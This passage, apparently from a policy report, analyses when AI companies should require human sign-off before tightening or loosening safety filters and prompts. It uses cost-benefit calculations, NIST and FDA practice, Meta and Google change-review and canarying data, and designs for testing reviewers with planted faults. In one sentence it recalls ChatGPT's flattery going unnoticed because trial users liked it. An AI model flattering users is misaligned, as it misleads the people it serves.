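A perfect reviewer would prevent 0.04 × $500,000 = $20,000 of harm on average, while a six-hour wait would allow $120,000 of harm, so holding the change would lose money even if the review were free. Approval would be worthwhile only if it took less than an hour, or less than half an hour if the reviewer caught half of the faults.

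DORA's advice is to make the normal process fast enough for emergencies. If an approver on call answered in 20 minutes, waiting would do about $6,700 of harm, and a reviewer with a 50% detection rate would prevent $10,000. That is better than no review, but the company can also release the change at once and have someone review it immediately afterwards. Holding is better than this only if:

share faulty × detection rate × harm the fault would do before the later review caught it > harm done while the change waits

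If the $500,000 of harm built up evenly over five days, a faulty filter would do $25,000 of it in the first six hours. Holding the change for a perfect six-hour review would therefore prevent only 0.04 × $25,000 = $1,000 more harm than reviewing it after release, at a cost of $120,000. By the same comparison, holding the routine prompt edit is narrowly worthwhile. If its harm built up at the same rate and reviewers caught half of the faults, an eight-hour hold would prevent about $167 of harm and cost $100 in delay.

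Medical regulators have used a similar exception. According to FDA (2008), makers of drugs and medical devices can make certain label changes as soon as they submit them to the US Food and Drug Administration, without waiting for approval. The agency proposed confirming that companies could use this route only to reflect new information, and could add or strengthen a warning only with sufficient evidence that the product causes the problem. An AI company could similarly require the engineer to attach an example of the misuse.

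NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* also provides for emergencies. One control allows people in named roles to override access restrictions under conditions set in advance, with a record of each use. Under another, which covers moving or deleting audit logs, organisations "do not require" two people's approval when public safety needs an immediate response.

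The later review still has to happen. NIST describes software that highlights changes nobody has approved or refused within a set time. If nobody reviews a tightened filter in that time, the software should alert a more senior person rather than automatically reverse the change, because reversing it would let the misuse start again.

Tightening can also do serious harm. A filter that blocked every mention of suicide could stop someone from finding a crisis line. If a quick test shows a risk like that, the company may do better to switch off the affected feature while someone reviews the new filter.

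### Loosening a safeguard

The existing safeguard stays in place while a proposal to loosen it waits for approval. The harm of waiting is usually inconvenience and lost business, so the company can use a slower and more independent review. In related guidance, NIST tells organisations to choose the most restrictive settings that still let them operate, and to document and approve any exceptions.

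Suppose a product team wants its filter to block fewer harmless chemistry questions. The new setting has a 5% chance of also letting through something dangerous, which would do $1 million of harm. Reviewing the change costs $1,000 in staff time and takes two days, and each day of waiting costs $5,000 in lost business. The review is therefore worthwhile only if it prevents more than $11,000 of harm.

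Two possible approvers would each find 60% of faults when working alone. One is a teammate who shares the author's assumptions and deadline. Under the nuclear engineers' formula for high dependence, the teammate would find only 30% of the faults the author missed. The other works outside the team and can block the release.

| | Teammate | Independent approver |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a fault the author missed | 30% | 60% |
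| Share of warnings the company acts on | 50% | 90% |
| Average harm prevented | $7,500 | $27,000 |
| Cost of review and waiting | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Net benefit | −$3,500 | $16,000 |

The teammate's approval costs more than the harm it prevents. The company should find a better approver rather than skip review, which would risk $50,000 of harm on average. The independent approver would be worthwhile even if the wait lasted five days.

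Google has used staff in a similar position for product launches. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes launch coordination engineers, who belong to Google's reliability organisation and have an incentive to put reliability ahead of other concerns, but whose role is advisory.

Whether an edit tightens or loosens a safeguard can be hard to tell. A new line in a prompt might make a model stricter about weapons but more permissive about medical advice. A company could run the same test requests on both versions and treat the edit as a loosening if the new version answered more of the dangerous requests in any category.

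Reversals also need a definition. Software could allow an immediate reversal only if the restored text exactly matched a recently approved version. The version should be recent because old instructions can be dangerous, as xAI found when a code update reactivated some of Grok's.

### Picking out the risky changes

A company with thousands of changes can't do the calculation by hand for each one. Meta uses software that estimates how likely a code change is to cause an incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions on past changes. The simplest used facts such as the number of files changed and the author's experience with them. With this version, holding the riskiest 10% of changes would have caught 27.9% of those that caused severe incidents, and holding the riskiest half would have caught 84.6%. With a language model trained on past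 changes, holding the riskiest 10% would have caught about 42%.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the score could catch 60% of the changes that caused incidents while flagging 10% of all changes. The table applies these proportions to the UK firms' 1.6% failure rate, assuming that each fault does $20,000 of harm and each review costs $300.

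| Changes reviewed | Share faulty | Expected harm per change | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6% | $320 | 94% |
| Riskiest 10% | 9.6% | $1,920 | 16% |
| Other 90% | 0.7% | $142 | Even perfect review loses |

Reviewing every change would barely be worthwhile, but reviewing the riskiest tenth would be worthwhile even with mediocre reviewers. Reviewers may still miss faults in the changes held for approval. If those changes include 60% of all faulty changes and reviewers detect half of the faults, they will stop 30% of all faulty changes.

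Meta also uses the score to decide which changes can skip the usual review. Some changes by engineers go live at once, and a person reviews them later. The safest need no human review. Some changes written by software go live after a delay, during which a person can object. An AI program reads most of these changes first. Each set of instructions for Meta's AI coding agent qualifies only if the changes it produced have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days.

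This system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Their incident rate was one-fiftieth that of other changes, and engineers reversed them a third as often. Adams and colleagues point out that these comparisons don't show cause and effect, because Meta did not assign changes to the system at random. In the older data from Abreu and colleagues, the safer half of changes caused severe incidents at less than a fifth of the rate of the riskier half, so selecting safer changes could explain much of the gap.

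These scores predict outages from ordinary code, so they apply to AI safety settings only by analogy. A model trained on outages might rate a new line in a system prompt as low risk if the change touches one file and comes from an experienced author. Meta's system also excludes changes by engineers to certain configuration files, which suggests the company doesn't trust it with every setting.

### When other safeguards can replace sign-off

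Automatic tests reduce the share of released changes that are faulty, while staged rollout and fast reversal reduce the harm each fault does. All three make human approval less valuable. The table uses the routine prompt edit again, where review costs $300.

| Safeguard already in place | Expected harm per edit | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | 6% |
| Automatic tests that catch 80% of faults | $1,000 | 30% |
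| Staged rollout that reveals 80% of faults at 5% of users | $1,200 | 25% |
| Both | $240 | Even perfect review loses |
| Reversal of every fault within four hours | $167 | Even perfect review loses |

A company with good tests and a working staged rollout could therefore let routine edits through without sign-off. The faults that tests miss are also likely to be harder for a reviewer to spot, so a reviewer who would find half of all faults might find a much smaller share of these.

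Google's *Canarying Releases* explains staged rollout using the example of a faulty release that makes 20% of requests fail. If that release receives only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. Staff could easily overlook such a small rise, so Google recommends measuring the new version's failures separately from the old version's. It also advises running one trial at a time, because overlapping trials can make each other's results hard to interpret. The three overlapping changes to Claude Code caused similar confusion.

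Automatic checks can also handle far more changes than people can. Davidovič and Beyer (2018) report in *Canary Analysis Service* that Google's system evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day, including configuration changes. Meta also uses staged rollouts and health checks for its configuration, according to its podcast announcement *Trust but Canary* (2026).

Rare harms are harder to catch in a trial on a small share of conversations. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day, and a bad edit causes a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000. Full release would produce ten dangerous answers a day. A trial on 5% of conversations would produce one every two days on average, with a 61% chance of none on the first day. Someone would also have to recognise the dangerous answer among that day's 50,000 conversations. Repeatedly testing the model with dangerous questions would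 probably reveal the fault sooner.

Fast reversal is valuable because some faults show up only in live use. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that Google now assumes every release may contain a bug. But reversal works only if someone notices the fault and restoring the old version stops the harm. ChatGPT's flattery went unnoticed as a fault for days because users in the trial seemed to like it.

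A data leak fails the second condition, and Google notes in its guidance that its calculation doesn't cover such incidents. If a new permission let an AI agent post customers' files publicly, a trial on 5% of a million customers could still expose 50,000 people. The company can't publish a model's weights in stages, because anyone can copy them once they're public. It should test changes like these in isolation and then hold them for approval, however good its monitoring is.

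NIST's controls fit that approach. They call for staff to analyse how a change will affect security and privacy before it goes live. They also describe a separate test environment, software that blocks unapproved changes, and a check after each change that safeguards still work. NIST lets organisations decide which changes need these steps. It has been adapting the controls to AI, but in October 2026 its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) listed only a concept paper and a draft outline for predictive AI.

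### How a company can test its own rule

The quickest test is to plant known faults in the approval queue. Staff could adapt them from past incidents, for example by weakening a refusal rule inside a long edit about formatting. A hidden tag would stop a planted fault from going live if a reviewer approved it. The faults should be rare, so reviewers don't learn to expect them.

Even a small test can be useful. If reviewers caught 5 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would be about 9% to 49%, which is wide but entirely above the 6% needed for the routine edit. A rule that needs a 30% detection rate would take a larger test to justify. For example, if reviewers caught 25 of 50 faults, the interval would be about 36% to 64%.

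Companies should also record how often reviewers alter a proposed change, and run the original and final versions through the same safety tests to see whether the alteration made it safer. If reviewers altered 120 of 1,000 proposed changes but only eight of the originals did worse on the tests than the final versions, most of the alterations concerned something other than safety, or something that the tests missed. Reading time can also help identify reviewers who approve large changes too quickly. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) mentions a review tool that has tracked it for this purpose since 2006.

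Neither method shows whether one kind of approver prevents more incidents than another. To test this, a company could randomly assign medium-risk changes to either a peer or a reviewer from outside the team. Every change would still get a review, and high-risk changes would stay with the strictest reviewers. People who didn't know which kind of reviewer had handled each change would then judge which changes had caused incidents.

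Meta has shown that a company can randomise reviews on this scale. Rigby and colleagues ran three trials of how it chooses code reviewers. One covered 82,000 code changes, and the other two covered 28,000 and 12,500 authors. In the last trial, when an author had asked only a team for a review, software named one of the three most suitable reviewers at random. This cut the time in review by 11.6%, with no sign that reviewers rushed. The trial did not test whether naming a reviewer prevented more incidents.

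Incidents are rarer than slow reviews, so a trial that counts them has to be large. The number of changes needed in each group is roughly:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of changes that fail under peer review, and p₂ is the share that fail under outside review. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The table uses an assumed p₁ of 1.6%.

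| Failure rate under outside review | Reduction | Changes needed in both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Half | About 5,800 |
| 1.2% | A quarter | About 27,000 |
| 1.44% | A tenth | About 184,000 |

A company making 1,000 medium-risk changes a year would need almost six years to detect a 50% reduction in incidents and 27 years to detect a 25% reduction. It could get an answer sooner by pooling results with other companies or by counting a more common outcome, such as changes that need repair. If 10% of changes needed some repair under peer review, about 4,000 changes would be enough to detect a 25% reduction in repairs.

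A test using planted faults would need the fewest changes. If peers caught 40% of the faults and outside reviewers caught 60%, about 190 planted faults would probably be enough to detect the difference. But the test would measure only detection, not any extra care that authors took because they expected an outsider to read their work.

To measure that extra care, the company would have to assign whole teams or authors to one kind of review, so that they knew what to expect. The trial would then need more changes, because one author's changes tend to succeed or fail together. If each author made 20 changes with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the trial would need about twice as many changes (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95).
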